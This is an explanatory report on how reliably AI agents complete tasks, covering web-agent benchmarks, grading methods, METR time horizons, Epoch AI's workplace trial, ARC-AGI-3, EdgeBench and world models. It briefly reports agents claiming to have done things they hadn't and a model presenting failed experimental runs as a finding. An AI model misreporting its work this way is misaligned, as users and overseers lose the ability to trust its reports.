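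Scores fell from 90% partly because the new test's tasks were harder. WebVoyager covered only 15 websites, and a language model had written many of its tasks. Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that could only type a query into Google and open a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of tasks on the new test.

Automatic grading accounted for another part. WebVoyager's grader is a language model that checks an agent's screenshots and final answer. When it ran on GPT-4o, it agreed with human judges only about 74% of the time. Agents often claimed in their final answers to have done things they hadn't, and the grader accepted those claims. Browser Use's high score had come from this method.

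The team's replacement, WebJudge, lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent met every requirement. It does not use the agent's final answer. Its verdicts matched human verdicts about 85% of the time. As the table shows, Operator's score on identical attempts ranged from 58% to 72% depending on which model graded them. For quite a few agents, the claim that they succeed "about half" the time is within the error of such grading.

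More than half of Operator's failures (57.7%) involved filters and sorting, often because it missed or misapplied a limit on price, number or date. It also overlooked unusual features of particular websites. Experience with a site could plausibly prevent these oversights, since an agent that has found a hidden menu can look there again. It is less clear that experience would stop an agent from misreading a number in its instructions.

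Independent tests later in 2025 produced lower figures. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 runs on Online-Mind2Web, using 12 language models inside two sets of agent software. SeeAct running on GPT-5 scored highest, at 42.3%, and the run cost $171. Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% and cost $1,577. GPT-5 was newer than the model in Operator, so its lower score suggests that the agent software or the grading method affected the results as much as the model did.

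### Web and computer-use scores in late 2026

Agents have improved a great deal since then. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, compares the model with rivals on several tests of computer use and office work.

| Test | What the agent does | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finds the right control on the screen of professional software | 92.7% | 87.3% (Fable 5) |
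| BrowseComp | Finds obscure information on the web | 91.5% | 90.8% (Opus 5) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Completes tasks on a desktop computer, with partial credit | 72.6% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Completes real-world work tasks | 59.3% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | Carries out professional work | 41.4% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |

In slides, Su had called finding the right place to click "the bottleneck" for agents that work from screenshots. ScreenSpot-Pro results suggest that developers have largely removed it. Agents now score low on longer tasks, which require many correct actions and some judgment about what the user needs. They are improving quickly there too. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 18.1% on AutomationBench.

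These are OpenAI's own figures, and each is the model's best result at any level of effort. OSWorld 2.0 also gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so a model could score 70% while completing far fewer than 70% of the tasks.

Scores on Agents' Last Exam depend heavily on the set-up. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that agents could complete only about one in four of its tasks, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had designed. Two months later, every model on OpenAI's list scored at least 48%. The two reports may have used different models, software or scoring rules, and either figure alone would make agents' performance on the exam seem more settled than it was.

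OpenAI also used Mind2Web, but to measure speed. It reported that GPT-6 Astra and its updated software completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as the earlier product. NeoCognition claims that leading developers "use" its founders' research, and this example supports the weaker reading of that claim, because OpenAI used Mind2Web to test a finished product.

### METR's task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, rather than quoting a single rate. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human working time. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

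GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds. By February 2026, two months before NeoCognition's launch, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the task by a factor of nearly 14. If the same curve continued, a user who wanted a 90% success rate would have to keep to tasks of about 14 minutes.

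This measure is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Between 2023 and 2026, that length grew from a few minutes to almost two working days. The statement that agents succeed about half the time would have been true in both years, so it is uninformative without a task length.

Estimates of long time horizons are uncertain. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original set took human contractors eight hours or less, so an estimate of more than 14 hours depends on few tasks of that length. METR had by then moved to a larger set, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models. Most of these estimates fell within the error ranges of the old ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities in AI research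 were also becoming harder to measure.

The headline horizons also apply mainly to programming, where, unlike in most office tasks, an agent can test its work as it goes. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding by METR that horizons for tasks done by looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year. At that ratio, Opus 4.6 would have a 50% horizon of 9 to 22 minutes for such work. Since NeoCognition wants its agents to operate business software, the shorter horizons are probably more relevant, at least where the software has no programming interface that an agent can use instead of the screen.

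### Tests against a professional's standard

Another standard for completing a task is whether a professional would accept the result. Cognition, which makes coding agents, applied this standard in FrontierCode 2.0, a test it launched in October 2026. The test grades a model's changes to existing software on whether its maintainers would accept them into the project. Code that runs can still fail if it duplicates an existing function or ignores the project's conventions.

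In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in the company's comparison. This is very close to Su's figure of one half, even though Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest models available and was tested in the field where agents are most capable. In OpenAI's September list, several models scored about 53% on the main part of the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, but scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

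Agents score much lower on freelance work. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an agent's product with one that a paid professional made for the same project, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agent succeeds only if a paying client would accept its work, with no credit for partial progress. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a success rate of 15.8% for the best agent, which ran on Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released.

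The AA-Briefcase test comes closer to the work NeoCognition has in mind. Its 91 tasks come from projects lasting several weeks, and the agent has to find what it needs in thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5 met a larger share of the marking criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

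An agent that meets most criteria may still rarely meet all of them, because errors compound. If a piece of work has ten requirements, and an agent has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time.

Most benchmarks give the agent a tidy folder that an expert has prepared for the task. *WorkWorlds* (2026) instead simulated a company and gave agents everything that an employee in a particular role could see. The share of criteria that agents met fell from 76.7% to 68.0%. This supports Su's view that the workplace is a separate source of difficulty, but the drop of about nine points is much smaller than the gap between an average agent and a dependable one. Better search might also reverse the drop without any learning.

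### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

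Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to each other. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this "is still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work.

In one failure they describe, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those missing answers as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

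In November, Epoch published results that included newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That is a serious weakness in an agent meant to teach itself, because it may learn from its own mistakes as if they were good examples.

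The score of zero out of 11 tasks understates what agents can do. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that agents have mastered lowers their score. The trial is also small, and one attempt per task isn't enough to measure how consistent a model is.

The models started with the information a new employee would have, but their work was marked by the standards of established staff. Some of the gap may be due to experience, which NeoCognition hopes its agents will acquire. A badly designed experiment is a different kind of failure, which even a new human researcher would ideally avoid.

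### Where "about half" is fair

Su's claim reasonably described the best web agents in 2025. Human judges scored the two leading agents in Xue and colleagues' test at 56% and 61%, and the best independent result later that year was 42%. When Su made the claim in April 2026, it was already too pessimistic for short, well-defined software tasks, and by September it was badly out of date for finding information on the web.

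The estimate that agents succeed about half the time still roughly holds when they get one attempt at a whole, demanding task and are graded strictly. The strongest models score between 49% and 60% on both FrontierCode 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. Current agents succeed less than half the time on freelance projects and on office work spread across thousands of files.

The figure will probably keep sounding right for some time, however much agents improve. Hong and colleagues note that developers often design benchmarks to distinguish the newest models from earlier ones, and a test on which every model scores 95% can't do that. As old tests become too easy, researchers replace them with harder ones, and the best scores return to the middle of the scale. The percentage may also measure something other than success. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts compare a model's work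 with a human professional's, so a score of 50% means that the two are about equally good.

A software vendor deciding whether to buy from NeoCognition would need a different number, the share of its customers' tasks that an agent gets right every time. If an agent ran a firm's monthly payroll and got each month right 99% of the time, the firm would still have about an 11% chance of at least one wrong payroll in a year. If learning the firm's rules raised an agent's success rate from 50% to 80%, that would be a large improvement by the standards of most benchmarks, but the firm still couldn't let the agent run payroll unsupervised.

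## Intelligence and expertise: the argument for specialized agents

Su thinks agents are unreliable mainly because they don't know the places where they work. His 2026 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair develops this idea into an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Work consists of millions of "micro-worlds". Every profession and company has its own rules, and two companies that use the same software set it up differently.
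2. These micro-worlds are too varied, and change too often, for one fixed model to hold them all.
3. Intelligence, the ability to reason through an unfamiliar problem from the information supplied, differs from expertise, the competence that a person or machine builds up in one place.
4. Agents must therefore learn on the job and acquire separate expertise in each micro-world.

The conclusion follows only if the third premise means that greater intelligence can't make up for missing expertise. Most people would accept that intelligence and expertise mean different things, but the dispute is over how far a very clever newcomer can get by reading, asking questions and trying things out.

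Su calls the rules of a micro-world its "local physics". Unlike gravity, these rules vary from one micro-world to another. For example, what happens to a $600 expense claim depends on a limit the finance department set years ago, which an agent can't deduce from general knowledge.

### Moravec's paradox and the success of coding agents

In the talk, Su asks why agents are so good at programming and "so terrible at anything else". His answer draws on Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could do some things that adults find hard, such as playing checkers, but struggled to see and move as well as a one-year-old. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives an evolutionary explanation. Human survival depended on walking but not on chess, so people walk well without effort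 and underestimate how hard it is.

Su (2025) proposed a modern version of the argument in *Computer Use*, the abstract of a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. AI now does well at mathematics and code but struggles with everyday computer work, partly because each environment has its own peculiarities and partly because the work depends on context.

The analogy is loose, because humans didn't evolve to use expense software. Employees find their own company's system easy because they have used it for years, and new employees often find it baffling. This supports Su's emphasis on experience, but it suggests that the difficulty comes from a lack of practice rather than a deep difference between kinds of task. Agents have also become much better at using software through a screen since he first made the comparison.

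Code suits language models because the instructions, the program and the error messages are all text. An agent can also use automatic tests to check within seconds whether a change worked, and a project's history records what earlier programmers changed and often why. Office work provides much less feedback, and an agent gets no error message when it books a meeting that annoys a colleague.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report on a benchmark discussed below, offers a rival explanation. According to the foundation, current reasoning models can automate work in any field where they have enough background knowledge and where correctness can be checked exactly. Developers use such checks to train the models. If this explanation is complete, office agents lag because developers haven't yet built enough practice tasks and checks for office work, and they could build these before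 deploying an agent in any particular office.

A developer could test the two explanations against each other by training an agent on thousands of simulated companies and then putting it to work in a real one. If the agent performed like an established employee from the first day, Su's second premise would look weak. If Su is right, the agent would start out behind and catch up only with time in that company.

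### What experts do differently

Su draws on the idea from cognitive science that experts know more facts about a problem and also see it differently. He says they recognize patterns, such as the likely source of a fault in a huge bug report, and grasp the deeper structure of a problem. They also know when a rule has exceptions and can tell when a result is good enough to stop.

His example is scheduling a meeting. Suppose an assistant has to find an hour for a finance director, a project manager and an outside lawyer to discuss a contract that the company must sign by Thursday evening. Their calendars leave three possible times.

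| Time | What the calendars show | What an experienced assistant knows |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 10:00 | The director is busy | The director keeps Wednesday mornings free for reading and will give one up for a contract |
| Thursday, 14:00 | The project manager is busy | The manager is seeing the company's largest client |
| Friday, 16:00 | Everyone is free | The signing deadline will have passed |

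A program that looks only for a shared gap chooses Friday, which is useless. The experienced assistant chooses Wednesday. Su describes the task as constrained optimization, which means finding the best option that satisfies certain fixed conditions. Here the deadline is the condition, and the assistant wants the least costly time that meets it:

cost of a time = total importance of what the attendees would have to give up

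If the reading counts as 1 and the client meeting as 10, Wednesday is clearly the better choice. The assistant has recognized a familiar kind of "busy", treated the task as a trade-off, and made an exception to the usual rule about the director's mornings. It also stops looking at that point instead of asking all three people for more dates.

A current language model could solve this at once if someone typed the third column into its instructions. That column is hard to get because in most offices nobody has written it down. Su uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve a problem from its context, and "expertise" to mean the ability to supply the right context.

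He also uses the distinction to explain why agents cost so much to run. A capable newcomer searches widely, perhaps trying a hundred approaches in parallel, while an expert goes straight to the few that are likely to work. Su thinks experts can do this because they have built a world model of their surroundings.

### The "world's smartest novice" and the threshold conjecture

Su called a plot of expertise against raw intelligence perhaps the most important figure in his talk. Without continual learning, a model gains no expertise as its intelligence increases, and becomes what Su calls the "world's smartest novice". It can attempt any problem, but it works each one out by brute force. Expertise rises slowly with intelligence under a weak learning method and steeply under a strong one. Su's example of a weak method is simple in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text it is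 given without any change to its weights. The comparison assumes every system has the same amount of time and experience.

Su's plot illustrates an idea and isn't based on measurements. Su describes intelligence and expertise as "largely orthogonal", meaning that a system can have much of one and little of the other. Yet both sloping lines rise to the right, so a more intelligent model gains more expertise from the same experience. In Su's plot, then, improving the underlying model is one way to make agents learn better.

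Su's hypothetical learning algorithm would remove that dependence above a threshold that AI Engineer's written version of the talk calls "escape intelligence". If E(I, T) is the expertise that a model of intelligence I reaches after working for time T, the conjecture is roughly this:

for some learning method there is a threshold I\* such that, whenever I ≥ I\*, E(I, T) grows without limit as T grows

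Su wondered whether existing models might already be good enough. If they are, a company with 15 employees could compete by improving the learning method and leave the expensive training of larger models to others. But this is a conjecture without data, and Su did not say how good a model would need to be.

NeoCognition's business could work even if expertise always levels off eventually. A payroll agent has a limited amount to learn, and it would be valuable once it was as good as an experienced clerk. The company would need to show only that a medium-sized model with three months' experience at a firm handles payroll better than the strongest general model on its first day there, which can be tested.

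### Allies: LeCun on specialization, Sutton on the "big world"

Other well-known researchers have reached similar conclusions by different routes. Goldfeder, Wyder and their co-authors, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, want the field to stop pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do whatever people can. They propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

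Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, loses to an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

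They base their case for specialization on those limits. The "No Free Lunch" theorem shows that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem, so an algorithm must suit the problems it is used on to do well. Training a model on many tasks may also cause "negative transfer", when training on one task makes it worse at another. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, succeeded by concentrating on a single scientific problem.

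This supports specialization by field better than specialization by company. No Free Lunch covers every possible problem, including many meaningless ones, whereas payroll departments share arithmetic, tax law and often the same software. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. They also doubt that models that produce text piece by piece can stay accurate over long tasks, and prefer other designs. NeoCognition shares their aim more than their method, since it is recruiting people to work on language models.

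Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed come closer to Su's second premise. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. He and Javed, a former student of his, have started a company called Oak Lab. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they explain their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

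Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, asked them whether developers could instead train models on artificial data or in simulations, as some makers of self-driving cars do. Javed answered that people have to decide which artificial data is good, and that teams of engineers have to keep correcting a simulator when it is wrong. He would rather have the agent build its own simulator and correct it from experience. When Huang mentioned that chatbots already store memories about their users, Sutton replied that "their weights never change". He doesn't count such systems as continual learners.

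Su is less strict, since he counts notes and other stored records as a form of learning. Sutton and Javed have a stake in this argument because, like Su, they are building a company on the claim that today's models need to learn continually.

### Objections and replies

Micro-worlds may be less varied than their number suggests. A program with 40 on-off settings has about 1.1 trillion possible configurations, so a model can't memorize every workplace. That doesn't prove it must learn on the job, because an agent can open the settings page and read the 40 values. Su's argument is strongest for information that isn't on any settings page, such as the director's willingness to give up a Wednesday morning.

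Another objection is that general methods have repeatedly overtaken specialized ones in the history of AI. In "The Bitter Lesson", the best-known statement of this point, Sutton (2019) advises researchers to prefer methods that improve with more computing power over methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but think their case for specialization still holds. As computing power grows, developers may need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. Su can give a similar reply, because he wants agents to learn about each workplace themselves instead of having engineers program in its rules.

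This reply is a stronger defense of specialization than of a company that sells it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. The foundation expects other general ideas to be built into models in the same way, which adds to the risk that the large laboratories will copy NeoCognition's.

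In AI Engineer's transcript, Su suggests that specialized agents could pass what they learn in private workplaces back to a general model, providing the next great source of training data. That would make the general model stronger, if customers allowed it.

The most commercially important objection is that good instructions and a long context might be enough. A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some models can now take in a million tokens, enough for a company's written policies and much of its correspondence. Uvi, the start-up that feeds company knowledge to other firms' agents, is betting on a similar idea.

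One reply is that someone has to write the instructions and keep them current, which is the manual customization that Su wants to eliminate. Another is that the context fills up. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens each working day would fill a million-token context in two weeks and read 25 million tokens in a year of 250 working days. It would have to condense that material and decide what to keep, and Su defines continual learning as a kind of compression of experience. So the objection may amount to a proposal that agents learn on the job by keeping good notes instead of updating their weights.

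### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar environment by exploring it. It consists of 135 small puzzle games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed the first time they played.

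An agent earns more for learning with fewer moves. Up to a cap, and for each level it completes:

level score = (moves by the human baseline ÷ moves by the agent)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels, which combine ideas from earlier ones, count for more. In the standard set-up, every model gets the same short prompt and no tools, and carries forward only the notes it selects.

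When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, so Su's phrase "smartest novice" seemed apt. Scores then rose rapidly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

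The Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the November scores come from two articles by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. All of these models learned the games from their context and their own notes, without changing their weights. Su had cited simple in-context learning as an example of a weak method, but it produced large gains in these games with stronger models, at least over the length of a game.

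Better memory also helped when the model stayed the same. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the test software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long records. On the 25 public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's score also rose, from 62.7% to 99.9%, when it used OpenAI's own memory features.

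Some teams went further by giving agents a better procedure for learning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% on the public games this way. *OPINE-World* (2026) also builds a program of the game and explores where that program might be wrong. It reports 78.4% on the benchmark's community leaderboard. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the benchmark's contest with 72.56%. The winning systems can run offline, so they don't depend on a commercial laboratory's model.

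These results come closest to supporting Su's conjecture, because they show a better learning procedure making up for a weaker model. But people designed the procedures with these games in mind, and such help doesn't always carry over to other games. In one early test, a hand-built set-up raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

The results weaken any claim that current models can't learn an unfamiliar environment, such as a workplace. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It kept shorthand notes on where objects were and what each control did. But Su's complaint about cost still holds. The best run cost about $340 per game, averaged over the 55 games in that test, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

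The games leave out much of what makes office work difficult. Their rules never change, every action has a predictable result, and a person can finish most of them in a few minutes. An agent can experiment freely in a game, but if it experimented with a live payroll, it would pay people the wrong amounts. The games also don't require it to remember anything for months or guess what a colleague wants. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as making "the same demands real-world tasks make of agents". By September the organization was more guarded, writing that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

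### EdgeBench: learning over a working day

*EdgeBench*, published in July 2026 by ByteDance Seed, the research arm of TikTok's parent company, comes closer to real work. Agents can spend at least 12 hours on each of its 134 tasks, which took human experts an average of 57 hours. The tasks cover science and machine learning (39), software (36), optimization (19), professional fields such as finance and law (19), formal mathematics (13) and games (8).

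Agents can get feedback by running their own tests as often as they like and by occasionally submitting their work to a separate judge, which applies hidden tests and returns a score or comments. The researchers ran five models three times on each task and recorded the best score so far, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
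| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

All five kept improving, but more and more slowly. The researchers fitted the average scores with a curve called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

S(t) is the score after time t, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half that ceiling. A larger β means a steeper rise. If β is 1, an agent reaches 75% of its ceiling at three times t_mid and 90% at nine times t_mid.

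Their theory treats a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes related ones easier. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has already earned:

dx ÷ d(log t) = β × x × (1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and it slows again at the end because little remains to be gained. Progress depends on the logarithm of time because the researchers assume that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required.

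The fit is very close, with a typical error of 0.39 points. Curves fitted to only the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within one point on average. The fit is close partly because of the method: a best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points, so the data support the general shape more firmly than this exact formula.

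Individual runs were much less smooth. In one, a GPT-5.5 agent tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably raised its best score. The biggest jump came after feedback identified the weakest part of the analysis and the agent concentrated on it. This resembles the way Su says experts narrow their search.

The most useful experiment for Su's argument tested whether agents were learning or just getting more chances to succeed by luck. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of 17 tasks in two ways, for 12 hours each. It worked continuously, keeping its files and feedback, and it also made six separate two-hour attempts from scratch, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so accumulated experience added about seven points.

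In a second comparison, on 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 with a million-token context led the same model with a 200,000-token context by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, although both versions could keep files and notes outside the context. A longer context therefore helps, but it doesn't replace the other ways of storing experience.

EdgeBench offers less support for separating expertise from intelligence. It measured how much models improved in two hours on 18 tasks where they started from similar scores. That gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and across the leading models it doubled roughly every three months. Newer general models learned better without any special method like the one NeoCognition hopes to find.

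Extra time made up for some of the difference between models. GPT-5.4 needed 12 hours to reach the score that Opus 4.8 had after two, while GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still hadn't reached it when their time ran out. If each model has its own ceiling, more experience will never fully close such a gap. The researchers caution that the fitted ceiling may not be an absolute limit. Su's conjecture also concerns a better learning method than these agents had, so the curves don't refute it. They do show expertise levelling off with the methods in use in mid-2026.

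Learning in an office would be harder for an agent than learning on EdgeBench. The benchmark leaves out tasks whose main difficulty is operating software by sight, which many office jobs involve. Each run covers one task, so an agent never has to apply what it learned to a later one. The judge also returns a verdict whenever an agent submits its work. In an office, an agent that filed an invoice under the wrong code might not find out until the end of the month, if at all.

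## World models: what it means for an agent to know its workplace

Su says that experts have built a world model of their surroundings, and NeoCognition promises agents that will learn one. In technical usage, a world model is a function that takes the current state of an environment and an action, and returns a probability for each state that could come next:

P(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is a possible next state. In an expense system, s would include every claim on file and who has approved it, and a might be "submit this claim". The model might give a 90% chance that finance pays the claim within two days and a 10% chance that finance holds it for review.

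To choose between actions, an agent also needs to know which outcomes are better. Many systems therefore add a value function, V(s), which rates how good each state is for the task. The value of an action is then the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

value of a = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), summed over every possible s′

A world model predicts what an action would lead to, whereas a policy picks an action directly from the situation. A clerk who gets a manager's approval for every large claim out of habit has a good policy but needs a world model to tell what would happen without the approval.

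Agents rarely see the whole state of their environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore treats the screen or message an agent receives as an observation that depends on the hidden state. The agent has to work out the rest of the state from its past observations and actions. This is normal in office software, where a screen shows only a tiny part of the database behind it.

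### Planning by prediction

An agent that plans with a world model repeats the same loop:

1. It proposes several possible actions.
2. It predicts the outcome of each.
3. It scores the predicted outcomes.
4. It carries out the action with the best score.
5. It compares the real result with the prediction.
6. It corrects the model if the two differ.

The agent can look further ahead by feeding a predicted state back into the model and predicting again. The number of steps it predicts is called the horizon.

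An agent with a fixed model can repeat the first four steps without learning anything about its workplace, so NeoCognition's promise depends on the last two.

### A short history and three meanings

The idea is much older than language models. *Business World Model* (Pang and Sayama, 2026) traces it through control engineering, psychology and AI. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to predict an environment so that an agent could plan. A year later Rich Sutton, now of Oak Lab, described Dyna, a design in which an agent learns a model from experience and then practises on experience that the model simulates. David Ha and Schmidhuber made the term "world model" popular again in 2018. Their system compressed what an agent saw into a short list of numbers, learned a model of how those numbers changed, and used that model to train a policy.

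Researchers now use the term so widely that Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Three uses matter here.

Many developers use "world model" to mean a simulator of the visible world. Google's Project Genie generates playable game scenes, and NVIDIA's Cosmos predicts physical scenes for robots and cars. Pang and Sayama don't count video generators such as OpenAI's Sora as world models, because these generators don't explicitly support planning. Simulators of the visible world learn how objects move, which doesn't help an agent predict whether the finance department will reject a claim.

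Other researchers ask a language model to describe what an action would do. The model was trained on millions of descriptions of websites, software and offices, so it can often predict what a button does without pressing it.

Su's usage is looser. In a talk published by AI Engineer, he described a "generalized notion of world model" that captures how a micro-world works and underlies an expert's perception, reasoning and judgment. This resembles what *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls an implicit world model, in which predictive knowledge is spread through a network and no separate part makes predictions. Zhu points out that even a policy can be seen as containing a world model in this sense. By that standard, any agent that works well in an office has one, so the phrase "world model of work" commits NeoCognition to very little. An explicit model would be easier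 to test, because a customer could have it predict the outcomes of the next 100 expense claims and count how many it got right.

### WebDreamer

The closest published work by a NeoCognition founder is *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which describes WebDreamer, a planning method for web agents. Yu Gu and Su conceived the project at Ohio State, and the start-up Orby AI supplied computing power.

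Earlier researchers had improved web agents with tree search, in which the agent tries a series of pages, backs up and tries another. On a live site the agent can't back out of an order it has placed or an account it has created. WebDreamer tries the actions in imagination instead:

1. GPT-4o looks at a screenshot and proposes several actions.
2. A further prompt removes the actions that are clearly irrelevant.
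3. A language model writes a short description of how each remaining action would change the page. For a longer horizon, it also imagines the next action and its effect.
4. GPT-4o rates each imagined sequence 1.0 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong. The software averages the ratings over several simulations.
5. The agent carries out the best-rated action, takes a new screenshot and starts again. It stops when it judges the task complete, reaches a step limit or repeats an action more than three times.

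In one illustration, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a search box. It clicks "Electronics", which scores 0.8.

WebDreamer roughly approximates P(s′ | s, a) by sampling a few written guesses about the next page instead of computing the probability directly. It has no step for correcting the model, so if GPT-4o wrongly predicts what a button does, it can make the same mistake again.

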